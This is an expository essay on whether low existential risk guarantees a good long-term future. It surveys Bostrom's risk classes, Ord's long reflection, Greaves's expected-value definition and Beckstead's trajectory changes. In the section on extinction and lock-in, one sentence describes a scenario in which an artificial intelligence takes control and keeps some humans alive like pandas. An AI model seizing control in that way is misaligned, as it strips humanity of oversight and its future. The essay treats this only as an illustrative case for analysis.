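# Whether reducing existential risk to a low level secures a good long-run future

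## The claim, and how it depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The subject took its name from *Existential Risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). Much of the writing since then concerns how large the risk is and how to reduce it. A smaller part asks what humanity would gain by succeeding. One answer is that it would gain nearly everything, because if the risk is low and stays low, people have time to argue, correct their mistakes and put off irreversible steps, and they will almost certainly reach a good future eventually. The rival answer is that a civilisation could be safe and still lose, through unforced errors, most of what it might have achieved.

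Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) makes the best-known recent case for putting safety first. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, also titled *The Precipice*, Ord called himself "really optimistic about the future we could have if only we survive". In another interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours told Ord it seemed "much more likely than not" that humanity would survive the dangers but then settle for a future far short of the best it could have achieved. Ord replied that this could be right, and that later generations could deal with it.

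The disagreement is partly about how future people will behave and partly about what "existential catastrophe" means. If a wasted future counts as an existential catastrophe, then a civilisation with low existential risk is by definition unlikely to waste its future.

### Extinction, lock-in and the measure of value

Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but either can happen without the other. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a catastrophe without extinction, in which an artificial intelligence takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive much as humans keep giant pandas. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that *Homo sapiens* could evolve into another species, or be replaced by one, without any disaster, provided the successors were also intelligent and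 sentient. Writers on the subject therefore use "humanity" as shorthand for intelligent life that began on Earth.

The non-extinction cases usually involve lock-in, where civilisation enters a state of values, institutions or power that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists a permanent world government, the legal status of digital minds and the division of resources in space as things that could be locked in. A lock-in can be good or bad, and a bad one need not hurt anybody at the time. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord gives the example of parents who decide not to educate their child. They cause no immediate suffering, but they may have fixed a terrible outcome for the child's whole life. Ord uses this comparison to explain why a world frozen at today's level would count as a catastrophe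 if humanity could have gone much further.

The same comparison shows the difference between potential and outcome. The unschooled child loses potential, because good lives that were once possible for it no longer are. Someone else might get an excellent education and never use it. For decades that person could still have changed course and had a good life, but the outcome may be just as poor.

On the scale used here, 100% is the best feasible future, which humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, and zero is immediate and painless extinction, the baseline Greaves uses. A pleasant world can score very low on this scale. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁸ years of life in total, and estimated that the reachable universe could support 10³⁴ years or more of biological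 human life. If value is proportional to the number of good years, a happy humanity that never left Earth would achieve at most about one part in 10¹⁶ of the value it could have had. On theories where value levels off as numbers grow, the same future would score far higher.

One imaginary case separates the main definitions. In it, a civilisation has made itself safe from war, plague and tyranny. Over a million years, its customs and aims shift a little each century, always towards things that matter less. Its people could turn back at any point but never do, and their whole future is worth 5% as much as the best feasible one. The case requires that they never turn back, because Bostrom treats a delay of even several million years as brief compared with the billions of years in which a civilisation could gather and use resources. A million years of drift followed by recovery would therefore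 lose almost none of the future's value.

### Bostrom's classes

The concept of existential risk included slow decline from the start. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his four categories, the "whimper", was a civilisation that evolves gradually but irrevocably until almost nothing people value remains. His main example was competition among replicators that wears down human values over a very long time. He thought this risk already mattered for policy because early choices might decide whether civilisation started on that path.

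The 2013 paper rebuilt the scheme around technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. Bostrom there distinguished four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, levels off, or collapses and recovers over and over.
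- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Anyone can in principle identify extinction and stagnation without a view about ethics, but identifying flawed realisation and subsequent ruination requires a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledged. By "dismally" he meant that the flaw allows only a small part of the possible value to come about. In one form of flawed realisation, a civilisation has mature technology but fails to put it to good use. It might replace people with machines that have no conscious experience, or fill the universe with minds much less happy than they could have been.

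A drift to 5% looks like a clear instance, except that the flaw must be "irremediable". That means people cannot feasibly correct it, and the drifting civilisation had a million years in which it could have done so. Read strictly, then, the four classes exclude the drift. But in the same paper Bostrom restates the definition of existential risk as the threat of extinction or of a "permanent and drastic failure" of intelligent life to realise its potential. On this wording the drift is an existential catastrophe, because a failure can be permanent even if success was possible throughout. Bostrom treats the two wordings as equivalent, which they are for the disasters he mainly had in mind.

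On the broader wording, the claim about safety is close to a tautology. If the total existential risk is 1%, humanity has at least a 99% chance of avoiding a dismal future, because the 1% includes that outcome. The hard part is showing that the risk is low, which requires grounds to believe that people would use their freedom well. Bostrom illustrated this difficulty by imagining a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. He observed that humanity would still face one serious existential risk, that of choosing unwisely.

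Even so, low risk in Bostrom's sense is a modest guarantee. It rules out dismal futures but leaves open how far above them humanity ends up. A future worth 40% of the best feasible one has lost more than half of what was possible, yet few would call 40% "but a small part". Bostrom said only that a civilisation that reaches maturity without a dismal and irremediable flaw has "a good chance" of realising its potential. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, attributes a much stricter standard to the field, under which a failure to "fully realise" the potential value, or to have the capacity to, would already be an existential catastrophe. Even a future worth 95% of the best feasible one would fail that standard. Bostrom's own conditions, "drastic" and "dismally", do not support so strict a reading, though it does reflect how easily people move from discussing lost potential to discussing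 disappointing outcomes.

### Ord's definition, and his answer about drift

Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He explains that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorts catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation continues in a terrible form. In the passages that Convergence Analysis collects, he allows for a remote chance of recovery, so long as most of the potential is gone. He also allows for catastrophes with delayed effects. If warming now made disaster centuries later almost certain, the catastrophe would occur at the point of no return.

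Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, asked Ord about a humanity that survives but makes the wrong choice about what to do with its future. Ord said that he does not classify this as an existential risk. He pictured people continuing on a bad path for millions of years when they could have turned back, and noted that there is no irreversible moment and the potential is never lost. Koehler objected that by the end it will have been lost, only very slowly. Ord agreed, but said that no ordinary person would call such a gradual loss a catastrophe. He called it "failure to achieve our potential".

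He also argued, on practical grounds, that the other catastrophes all involve relatively sharp moments, and that a method broad enough to study slow failure alongside them would be much vaguer. He conceded that a definition covering every such case would be "even nicer".

For contrast, Ord described a society in which a few people live fairly well and oppress everyone else. Advanced technology, perhaps genetic engineering, lie detection or surveillance, makes the arrangement permanent, and average value is very small compared with what was possible. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this is an existential catastrophe because this social order could destroy humanity's potential within, say, a century, and that the catastrophe is the lock-in itself.

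If the oppressive order also achieves 5% of the best feasible future, it has the same value as the drifting civilisation, but Ord's definition counts only the oppressive order as an existential catastrophe. His reasons concern what the word "potential" covers, how people ordinarily use "catastrophe", and what makes a field of research manageable. None of them implies that drift is less bad. We therefore can't infer the chance of drift from a low level of existential risk in Ord's sense.

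His book complicates this by counting "desired dystopias", bad worlds that people enter willingly, as existential catastrophes. In one example, humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable they are. That mistake has a point of no return, so it fits the definition well. In another, the world forever fails to recognise some form of injustice. This also fits if something prevents people from correcting the failure, but if they merely go on not noticing the injustice, it is hard to distinguish from the drift Ord set aside in the interview.

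### Definitions by expected value

Five years before the book, Ord had helped to propose a different definition. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) begins with a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say that it isn't, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the others. But if humanity does escape, it becomes odd to say that it was, because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that this problem arises because potential comes in degrees. They proposed to call an existential catastrophe any event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its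 probability. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe. If humanity escapes, that is an existential eucatastrophe, their term for an event after which expected value is much higher than before.

It is hard to find an event in the drift that meets this definition. Suppose the safe civilisation starts with a 60% chance of reaching the best feasible future and a 40% chance of drifting to one worth 5% as much. Its expected value is then 62% of the best feasible. If its prospects worsen evenly over 10,000 centuries until only the 5% remains, each century removes 0.0057 percentage points, which is never much more than a thousandth of what was left. No century contains a catastrophe, but 57 of the 62 points are gone by the end. Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred to think in terms of events. They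 found it clearer to speak of a eucatastrophe that failed to happen than of a catastrophe lasting billions of years when life could have arisen on a planet but did not. The drift would be a similar case, in which a great good never came about.

Greaves worked the idea out in more detail. Let E be the expected value of humanity's future, E(C) its expected value on the supposition that event C happens, and E(X) its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

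E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90%, and considers 50% reasonable as well. The supposition has to be causal. Imagine a dictatorship that is secretly permanent, and imagine that the population one day finds out. The discovery is terrible news, and an observer who simply updated on it would see expected value collapse. But the discovery did not make the regime permanent. Greaves therefore asks what would follow if the event were brought about, with everything it does not cause left as it was, and on that test the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it.

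She adds that the loss should be permanent, to exclude a short burst of enormous suffering after which history returns to normal. A permanent loss, in her usage, lasts for all of humanity's future, and she treats irreversibility as a further, optional condition. Bostrom's two wordings blur this distinction. The drift is permanent because nobody ever corrects it, but it remains reversible throughout.

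The drift passes Greaves's test if the whole million years counts as the event C. With the odds above, expected value falls from E = 62 to E(C) = 5, a loss of 92%, which meets even the 90% threshold. But Greaves finds it natural, though not obligatory, to reserve "event" for definite happenings, so that founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event and never founding one is not. A drift made of countless small omissions may not count as an event in that sense.

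The other way is more troubling. Suppose the safe civilisation always had a 97% chance of drifting and a 3% chance of reaching the best feasible future. Its expected value at the start is 7.85% of that future's value. Drifting lowers this by 2.85 points, a 36% loss, which is below the 50% threshold. Greaves makes the general point that an outcome that was already very probable is close to the status quo, so its arrival is no catastrophe. The more likely safe societies are to squander their future, therefore, the less doing so counts as an existential catastrophe, and existential risk can be low even if the future's expected value was poor from the start.

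Her paper also bears on Ord's reply to Koehler. Greaves considers three things that "potential" might mean. If it is the value of the best future that remains possible, the drift does not reduce it, but neither does a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, which surely ought to count as a catastrophe. If it is the value to expect provided humanity follows the best possible course, the drift again does not reduce it, and Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not follow that course. If potential is plain expected value, as she recommends, it is lost during the drift, so Ord can say that it was never lost only by using one of the two readings she rejects. A defender could answer that most people under a dictatorship are unable to take the better course, whereas the drifting people are able to but do not. That difference affects who is to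 blame and what might have helped, but not how much value is lost.

### The claim in a form that could be false

Changing the definition of existential catastrophe changes how losses are classified but not their total. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, P, from the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids it, K. Suppose that, of a hundred equally likely futures, ten end in extinction or an imposed tyranny and are worth nothing, forty drift to 5%, and fifty reach 100%. The average is 52%. If drift is not a catastrophe, P is 90% and K is about 58%. If drift is a catastrophe, P falls to 50% and K rises to 100%. Under the second definition, every civilisation that avoids catastrophe does very well, but this is not reassuring, because only half avoid it.

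Ord's definition removes most, but not all, of this circularity. A free society that thought for a long time and then made an irreversible mistake would have destroyed its potential, so a low level of existential risk in his sense already means that such a mistake is unlikely. To find out whether safety leads to a good future, one has to avoid assuming this in the premise.

The premise is that the total chance of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or a lock-in imposed against people's will is small over all future time. The claim is that a civilisation in this position, free to go as slowly as it likes, will almost certainly realise most of the value of a best feasible future. Unforced errors count against the claim whether or not people could have undone them.

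## Why survival was thought to be nearly enough, 2003 to 2014

The early case for putting survival first began as an argument about how quickly humanity should settle space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that until humanity does so, energy from stars that could have supported good lives is lost for ever. He estimated that this loss is enormous, but argued that the chance of never settling space at all matters far more.

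### From lost lives to lost chances

Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. With technology that other authors had already sketched, computers built from the resources around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated human minds at a time, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ a second by his rounding. His more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and no simulated people, still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives a second.

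These figures represent a loss of value only if the lives would have been worth living. Bostrom thought this a modest assumption, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably also provide "at least the minimally favorable conditions" for such lives. He also thought the loss would be enormous on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up the good of different people and does not heavily discount later goods.

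A utilitarian therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, since settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more lives than almost any charity could save. Bostrom rejected this conclusion because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might change the date of settlement by years or decades. A delay would lose a small fraction of the time available, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all or nearly all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The figure makes sense if civilisation could use these resources for at least a billion years, because 1% of a billion years is 10 million. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million.

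Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" and choose safety over speed wherever the two conflict. He made an exception for people with a "person-affecting" view, who hold that our obligations are mainly to those who already exist or will come to exist, and that a potential person who never lives has lost nothing. People alive today could enjoy a settled universe only if life-extending technology arrived in time. Someone with this view therefore has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the near-certainty that they will die of old age if progress is slow.

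The main argument compares when humanity settles space with whether it does, and leaves out how well the settlers use what they find. Bostrom's definition of existential risk did cover futures that drastically curtail humanity's potential, but his abstract equated safety with "the probability that colonization will eventually occur". A civilisation could, however, settle the supercluster successfully and still waste most of it by filling it with lives barely worth living. According to a reference entry titled *astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase for the value lost through delayed expansion, whereas later authors typically use it for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion.

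### What a year of delay costs in galaxies

Later work in cosmology made the loss from waiting look even smaller. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* how much of the universe humanity could still reach and how fast that region is shrinking. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth today can only reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains some 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. Around three galaxies pass out of reach each year.

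| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together |

The percentages barely change for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster. They depend on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that they may not hold if the universe's expansion is not accelerating.

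Ord thinks the relative loss is what matters, and in his 2020 book he denied that receding galaxies should push humanity into "a grand strategy of haste". It takes 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable volume, so on this measure cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of at least 50 million years, five times Bostrom's figure. A pause of 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed, would reduce the reachable volume by two parts in a million.

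Ord also identified other possible benefits of delay. He argued that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the speed of spacecraft or the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, or if it improves by that much the quality of what civilisation does in each galaxy it reaches. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that people should accept delay for the sake of safety, but Ord's point about quality gives even a safe civilisation a strong reason to keep waiting until it knows what it wants to do.

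However, these figures cover only the loss of galaxies. A civilisation that waits is also exposed each year to any remaining risk of existential catastrophe. If that risk is one in a million per year, the expected loss from it is about 5,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Ord also noted that the values of a very long-lived civilisation could drift until quite different aims had replaced the original ones, and he thought it unclear whether this would generally be for better or worse. The slow loss of galaxies means that people could think for a very long time and lose little of what they could reach, but it doesn't show that they would do so or that their thinking would go well.

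### Maxipok

In his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom turned the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste* into a rule for anyone acting from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". The rule, which he called Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, so a few wrong answers would not refute it, but frequent or high-stakes errors would count against it.

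The definition of an OK outcome excludes only dismal futures, so an OK outcome could be worth 40% or 95% of the best feasible future. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the 95% outcome.

The effect appears in a simple example using P, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K, the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If catastrophes are worth nothing, the expected value of the future is P × K. Suppose P is 80% and K is 50% of the value of the best feasible future, so the expected value is 40%. Raising P by one percentage point brings it to 40.5%, while raising K by one point brings it to 40.8%. Raising K adds more value in this example, but under Maxipok only the increase in P would count.

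A defender of Maxipok can answer that K may already be close to 100%, leaving little to gain, or that nobody today may be able to do much to change it. Only the first answer gives any reason to expect that a safe civilisation will do well. If K is 50% and nobody can raise it, Maxipok may still be good advice, but humanity should expect to lose half of what it could have had, even after it becomes safe.

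### Beckstead's objection

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) accepted that the long-run future matters most but questioned whether this makes reducing existential risk the priority. In the argument he examined, humanity's future influence may be astronomically large, so the expected value of the future is too, and maximising humanity's long-term potential matters most. Some actions reduce existential risk by amounts that are not ridiculously small, so the argument concludes that the best action depends primarily on its effect on existential risk. Beckstead replied that this conclusion follows only if reducing existential risk is the most effective way to improve the long-run future, and that Bostrom had not shown this. Bostrom had compared safety with faster development and ordinary short-term benefits, but not with other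 changes that might last just as long.

Beckstead called such lasting effects trajectory changes. He pictured the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time, and he counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example of changing it. In the narrower sense used here, a trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, other than a change in the chance of existential catastrophe.

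One of Beckstead's examples is the Constitution of the United States. The men who wrote it could easily have written something different. It still shapes what the government does, and its legal standing makes it hard to amend, which helps the original choice last. Beckstead contrasted this with Thomas Edison's light bulb. If Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later, so he made electric light available sooner but did not change where the world was heading.

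Suppose the first settlers of space adopt an equally durable charter, with a flaw that makes everything afterwards 2% worse than it might have been. This loss is not drastic, and the outcome is OK in Bostrom's sense. By Ord's figures, though, the loss is as great as that from 100 million years of delay. Beckstead did not think it enough to point out that extinction is far worse than a small flaw, because an action certain to make the whole future one millionth better is worth about as much as one that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. The choice between them depends on how hard each is to achieve and how many people are already working on it.

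Later generations might be expected to repair the flaw, and Beckstead agreed that people in the future will generally be able to solve any problem that we could solve for them now. But he gave two exceptions, either of which could happen in a peaceful and safe society. People's values may have changed so that they no longer see a problem, or a standard may have become so entrenched that replacing it is not worthwhile.

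Beckstead's examples are better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it lasts. The Constitution is less than 250 years old, and Beckstead thought it unlikely that the far future would inherit many of today's institutions exactly as they are. He needed evidence that an early choice about norms or values could still matter after millions of years, but his historical cases are too recent to provide it. A decade later, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) raised a similar worry in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They argued that the further ahead we look, the harder it is to predict what any action will do. Extinction and other existential catastrophes are exceptions because each has a clear mechanism that makes it last, while most efforts to improve the far future in other ways depend on more speculative chains of cause and effect.

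This is a serious reason for people today to concentrate on existential risk, but it is not a reason to expect a safe civilisation to do well. A flaw reduces the value of the future just as much whether or not anyone today can predict or prevent it.

Since small trajectory changes are hard to foresee, Beckstead thought that people trying to bring about good ones might do best with broad measures, such as improving education, science and political systems. He did not claim that these measures were better than targeted work on particular risks, which he still considered promising. Bostrom did not object to broad measures as such, and said that Maxipok is neutral between direct and indirect methods. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that broad measures might also lower existential risk, for example if a better-educated electorate demanded better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

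In a follow-up essay, Beckstead restated his view that the astronomical waste argument really shows that consequences for the distant future overwhelm purely short-term ones. He added that the waste may involve changes in quality, so a universe full of people whose lives are much less good than they could have been would also count as astronomical waste.

### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent Bostrom the post in advance and published Bostrom's e-mailed answer with it. Bostrom began by warning that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until all that remains is "do what is best", which is true but useless. A helpful rule has to reflect what the world is like as well as what our concepts allow.

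He then pointed out that existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes, because it includes getting permanently locked into a "radically suboptimal state". He wrote that the concept is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. It is less useful if many roughly equally likely futures vary continuously in how good they are, and people then need "a more complicated calculation". He gave two reasons to think the division might be sharp. Extinction is all-or-nothing, and civilisations that start out good enough might in many cases "over time asymptote to the optimal track".

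Bostrom's idea was that a decent civilisation would approach the best possible one asymptotically, improving until hardly any gap remained. If so, its starting point would make almost no difference. A civilisation that begins by achieving 10% of what it could each year, and halves the shortfall every million years, loses about 0.13% of the possible value over a billion years. One that begins at 50% and improves at the same rate loses about 0.07%. But one that improves quickly and then settles permanently at 60% loses about 40%, however long it lasts.

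*Beyond Existential Risk* expresses the idea as a threshold, where any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve, say, 90%. The paper traces the main defence of Maxipok to this 2013 exchange, and uses the name Dichotomy for a more precise version of the claim that futures divide sharply.

Beckstead agreed that the central question was whether advanced civilisations could settle into a wide range of stable conditions, or whether those that survive long enough converge on something close to the best. He added that Bostrom's argument requires a high degree of confidence in convergence. A simple example supports him. Suppose existential risk is 10%, and that civilisations which avoid catastrophe have an 80% chance of converging on the best feasible future and a 20% chance of settling for futures worth 50% as much on average. K is then 90%. Even with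 convergence this likely, making it certain would add nine percentage points to the expected value of the future, as much as removing all existential risk would.

### What the two premises rested on

The early case needed two premises to get from survival to a good future. The first was that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. The second was that decent civilisations keep improving until they are close to the best possible. The second premise would help explain the first, because continued improvement would move surviving civilisations out of the middle range.

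The best evidence offered for a sharp division was extinction. Humanity either dies out or survives, and if it dies out, nearly everything is lost. But that does not establish how good the future will be if humanity survives. Counting radically suboptimal lock-ins as catastrophes adds little, because it does not make a future worth 40% or 60% any less likely. Bostrom's figures for stars and lives did not help either. They measure how much a civilisation could achieve with the resources of space, and they apply equally to one that uses those resources badly.

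Bostrom supported self-improvement only with the remark about the optimal track, which he presented as "a thought" that bears on the question and did not defend further. Beckstead came closest to an argument in the exchange when he observed that future people can usually fix what we could fix. That is a good reason to expect a safe civilisation to correct mistakes that it recognises and has the means to correct, but it may not recognise mistakes in its own values.

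Bostrom also conceded in his reply that global values and the degree of coordination might vary more or less continuously in some scenarios, and that the long-term value of the future might vary with them. This affects both premises. How much it matters depends partly on unsettled questions about what makes an outcome good, so he thought a full assessment would have to account for uncertainty about ethics. He thought people with different views might agree on a promising goal, which was to create a civilisation that "can be entrusted to resolve normative uncertainty well" where evidence and argument can settle the matter, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they cannot. Creating such a civilisation is a more demanding aim than survival.

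## Ord's plan of 2020, and the objections to a long period of reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed a "grand strategy for humanity" with three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It then spends as long as it needs on the long reflection, working out what future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. This phase is meant to settle the hard questions about value that Bostrom had hoped to entrust to a future civilisation. In the third phase, which Ord calls achieving our potential, humanity brings about the future it has chosen.

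### Why Ord puts safety first

Ord's plan starts from the claim that technology has given humanity the capacity to destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he put the existential risk this century at about one in six. He thought humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at that level of risk, so the dangerous period must end fairly soon, either in catastrophe or in safety.

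Ord divides the work of the first phase into preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Preserving it means escaping the immediate dangers, through direct work on the most pressing risks and early changes to norms and institutions. Protecting it means building safeguards that keep risk low permanently. He compares the first task to putting out fires and the second to installing alarms and sprinklers. The second task requires institutions and habits, especially prudence and patience, that lead later generations to take each new risk seriously from the start. It doesn't require people to foresee every future danger. If humanity escaped this century's dangers without building lasting safeguards, new dangers would arrive before it had finished reflecting.

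Ord says that moral philosophers have mostly studied wrong actions and bad outcomes, and that the study of what would be very good is at a much earlier stage. The long reflection would require better theories for comparing what people's descendants might achieve. It would also require scientists, engineers, economists and political theorists to find out which futures are feasible and how to reach them. Proposals for its length range from "centuries (or more)", in Ord's book, to perhaps a million years, in a 2018 interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, according to a summary that the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*.

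Ord had several reasons for this order. Some choices about what to do with the universe may be impossible to revise, so humanity should prepare and think carefully before making them. Only people living during the dangerous period can bring humanity through it, whereas later generations can work out what an ideal world would be. Ord also considered whether some other goal might rival survival, such as creating infinite value, if that is possible. He replied that humanity would have a much better chance of achieving that too if it survived, so the question could wait for the reflection. He saw no harm in starting to reflect now, but did not think it urgent.

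Ord arrived at this order of phases by asking what humanity would do if all its generations could act together as one agent. He acknowledged to Wiblin and colleagues that real people would fight over the outcome, and that getting close to the ideal would be a serious challenge. His reasons therefore concern what a coordinated humanity ought to do first, and are not evidence that real people, once safe, would go on to the second and third phases.

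### What "almost impossible to fail" covers

Ord comes closest in the book to promising a good future when he says that lasting safeguards would make it "almost impossible to fail". Elsewhere he shortens this to "impossible to fail", though he also writes that zero risk would be an impossible target. He requires only that the total risk over all future time stay small, and gives the example of a risk that shrinks every century.

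In this passage, "fail" means to suffer an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, whether by extinction, collapse or lock-in. The remark therefore does not cover slow drift, and it does not clearly cover a civilisation that settles permanently for 60% of the value of the best feasible future, since most of the potential value would survive. Both would count as failures in everyday speech, so readers could easily take the word more broadly than Ord's definitions allow.

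Ord used stronger words in a talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, in which he imagined people looking back on the present as a time of extreme risk and of humanity "guaranteeing its long and flourishing future". He was describing how later generations would remember this period if humanity made it that far, not estimating how likely a flourishing future is. In the interview he was more cautious, saying he wanted to show the shape of humanity's potential and not necessarily the most likely future.

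Ord stated the claim most clearly in 2026, in the discussion below Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Dai (2026) had argued that humans are too flawed for extra thinking time to be enough. Ord replied that if people "remove the traps where we could get stuck" and give the process long enough, "we should get there". As evidence, he cited humanity's progress over the last three thousand years, often in periods when very few people were free to think about such questions. Ideally, he would allow thousands of years more.

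"Should" is weaker than "almost certainly will", and Ord's condition requires more than low existential risk. A society might get stuck in a comfortable but mediocre way of life without suffering a catastrophe in Ord's sense. If that counts as a trap, removing the traps already requires much of what the reflection is supposed to achieve.

### The argument in five premises

Ord does not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but getting from safety to a good future by way of reflection takes five premises:

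1. Humanity's potential is intact. When the reflection begins, people can still reach futures close to the best feasible one.
2. Time is ample. Waiting costs little, and no catastrophe cuts it short.
3. Reflection improves judgement. Given enough time, people come to see which of the feasible futures are good.
4. Nobody does anything irreversible in the meantime.
5. People act on what they find.

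Existential security establishes some of these and not others.

| Premise | Does it follow from existential security? |
|---|---|
| Potential is intact | Mostly. Security protects the options that remain, but doesn't restore any that people gave up to reach it. |
| Time is ample | Yes, so far as catastrophe is concerned. The cost of waiting is low for a separate reason, the slow loss of reachable galaxies. |
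| Reflection improves judgement | No. |
| Nothing irreversible happens | In part. Irreversible catastrophes are unlikely by definition, but smaller permanent losses may not be. |
| People act on what they find | No. |

If the first two premises are certain, and each of the other three has a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 86%. At 80% each, it falls to 51%. Being 95% confident in all three together requires more than 98% confidence in each. A civilisation might also reach a good future by luck or another route, so the overall chance could be higher than these figures. Even so, "almost certainly" leaves little room for doubt about any of the last three premises.

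Some objections to the long reflection imply that it would go wrong even under good conditions, while others imply only that people are unlikely to carry it out. Ord can accept many objections of the second kind, because he is recommending a plan, and a plan can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail. But these objections count fully against the prediction that a safe civilisation will do well.

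### Whether more time to think would improve people's judgement

The main evidence for the third premise is historical. Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes an interview in which MacAskill noted that Aristotle defended slavery despite being highly intelligent and morally committed. MacAskill inferred that people today probably hold views just as bad. The example is also encouraging, because later generations rejected Aristotle's view.

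The cause of the improvement is less clear. Dai bases his own hope on moral progress but calls it mysterious. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change people's values, and so doubts that it will in future. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that technology had made decent behaviour easier. A noble in 1526 had many uses for slaves, whereas a rich person in 2026 can pay for services instead. The commenter also pointed out that people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it.

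If wealth and incentives caused most moral progress, a long period of reflection might add little. Deliberation surely caused some of it. MacAskill's central example of moral progress in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the Quaker campaign against slavery, which Benjamin Lay inspired. But Ord's inference from three thousand years of progress is sound only if the causes of that progress would continue in a safe world, and neither he nor Dai shows that they would.

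The pseudonymous writer Larks argues in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that some of those causes would disappear. War and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world. Engineering rewards careful reasoning and raises its status, and the same habits are useful in moral philosophy. In a world with little war, capped populations and no settlement of space, ideas would spread mainly because they were fun to believe, signalled something attractive about the believer, or stigmatised everyone else. Without growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would put their effort into politics and produce moral propaganda. Larks concludes that people should reflect while the economy grows and humanity spreads through space, instead of postponing either.

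Larks deliberately attacked a harsh version of the proposal and acknowledged that its supporters might not have meant that version. The evidence is also thin. One of the two main examples is Larks's claim that untrue political ideas have become more entrenched in universities than in private business, which depends on Larks's own view of which ideas are untrue. The other is Japan during its centuries of isolation, which made no great advance that Larks knows of. War and trade are also a poor check on moral error, since slave-owning empires often succeeded at both.

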